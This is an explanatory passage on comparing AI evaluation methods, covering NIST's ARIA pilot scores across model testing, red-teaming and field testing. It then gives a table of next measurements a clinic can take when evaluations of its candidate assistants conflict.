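Another approach is to apply several methods to the same systems and compare the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing: model testing (which checks claimed capabilities), red-teaming and field testing. In the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, tested seven applications from five organisations. Each had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or give travel advice.

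The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. Spoilers, for instance, stood in for private or dangerous information. Annotators read 508 conversations and answered questions about them, and human testers filled in questionnaires. In the same report, NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall score | Average of the three levels |
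|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

The last column isn't in the report. Each row covers a different application and task, so the rows can't be compared with one another, but each level of testing produced the highest risk score in one row. For the meal planner, eight fixed prompts produced a higher score than the red team did, although the clinic might expect attackers always to find the most problems. Those prompts asked for the same barbecue meal under a series of new conditions, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a wish for raw food. The application may have been worse at keeping track of such conditions than at resisting the attacks.

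Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Five of the annotators' questions were the same at all three levels. On those alone, red-teaming gives the highest average for the television application, at about 3.7, compared with 2.9 for field testing. The field-test score was higher overall because it also included the testers' questionnaires, which gave a score of 5.00. But the testers' score was 0 on whether the application had revealed spoilers, so they seem to have been unhappy with something else, such as how helpful it was.

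Each overall score is the highest of the three level scores, which works somewhat like a gate because two good results can't hide a bad one. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind these scores, which arranges measurements in a tree and summarises each branch in turn. In one of its examples, one branch contains the values 1 and 3, and another contains 2 and 2. Averaging gives 2 for both branches, while taking the maximum gives 3 and 2, so the high score stays visible. ARIA took the maximum only at the top of the tree, so averaging could still hide bad results lower down. For example, one of the meal planner's risk questions scored 9.00, but it was averaged into a model testing score of 6.30.

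Greenberg and colleagues warn that these trees don't yet include good measures of uncertainty, and so are better suited to describing a system than to comparing systems. The annotators' judgements also depended on calibration. They found a violation of the application's rules in 29% of their yes-or-no decisions before calibration and in 18% afterwards. The second set was much smaller, so differences between the conversations may explain some of the change. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA isn't a certification programme, and later versions will let organisations adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

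### Conflicts and the next measurement

When two methods disagree, the clinic should first check that both were applied to the same version of the assistant, with similar messages and comparable questions. It should also check whether the results really conflict, since patients can prefer A even when A is the more dangerous assistant, just as lay voters and experts often disagree about a single pair of replies. If the conflict remains, the clinic can look for a measurement that would give a different result under each possible explanation.

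| Conflict | Likely causes | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients prefer A, but A fails the rubric | Patients can't see the fault, or the criterion penalises something harmless | Clinicians read the replies that won votes but failed the criterion, without seeing either result. If they find no harm, the criterion needs changing |
| B passes the rubric, but clinicians reject it | The rubric lacks a criterion, or the clinicians disagree about the standard | Each clinician independently names the fault. If they name the same one, the clinic adds it to the rubric; otherwise it settles the standard first |
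| Clinicians approve of B, but patients dislike it | B is cold or unclear, or patients want reassurance that B rightly withholds | Patients vote on warmer, plainer versions with the same advice. If B still loses, the advice itself is probably what they dislike |
| The model judge passes replies that a clinician fails | The judge is biased, or the criterion is ambiguous | A second clinician grades the same replies on that criterion. If the clinicians agree, the judge is probably at fault |
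| The red team breaks B, but a random sample contains no failures | The trigger is rare in real use, or the sample was too small | The clinic counts the trigger in patients' messages and tests B on those messages |
| Fixed tests find more faults than the red team | The fixed tests are harder, or the testers lack skill or time | The testers attack an older assistant with known faults. If they find few of them, the clinic needs better testers or more time |
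| The scores look good, but experts are uneasy | The tests miss a fault, or the experts dislike an unfamiliar style | Experts mark the replies that bother them, and the clinic scores the old and new versions for the common fault |
| The model judge and voters rank the best assistants differently | The scores are too close to the maximum, or voters value something the rubric omits | The clinic repeats both tests on harder messages. If the scores spread out but the rankings still differ, it reads the voters' reasons |

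Most of these measurements are small. Having two clinicians read 50 replies that won votes but failed a criterion would cost $2,000 at the clinic's rates. The review could keep the clinic from rejecting a good assistant because of a badly written criterion.

Sometimes the clinic will have to decide before it has an answer. If the conflict concerns a gate, such as whether B plays down emergencies, the clinic should keep its telephone line for now. This also carries risk, because the telephone line misses emergencies too, and a long delay could harm patients if B is better, so the clinic should set a date for the missing measurement. If the conflict is only about which of two acceptable assistants is better, the clinic can choose the cheaper one and collect more votes later.
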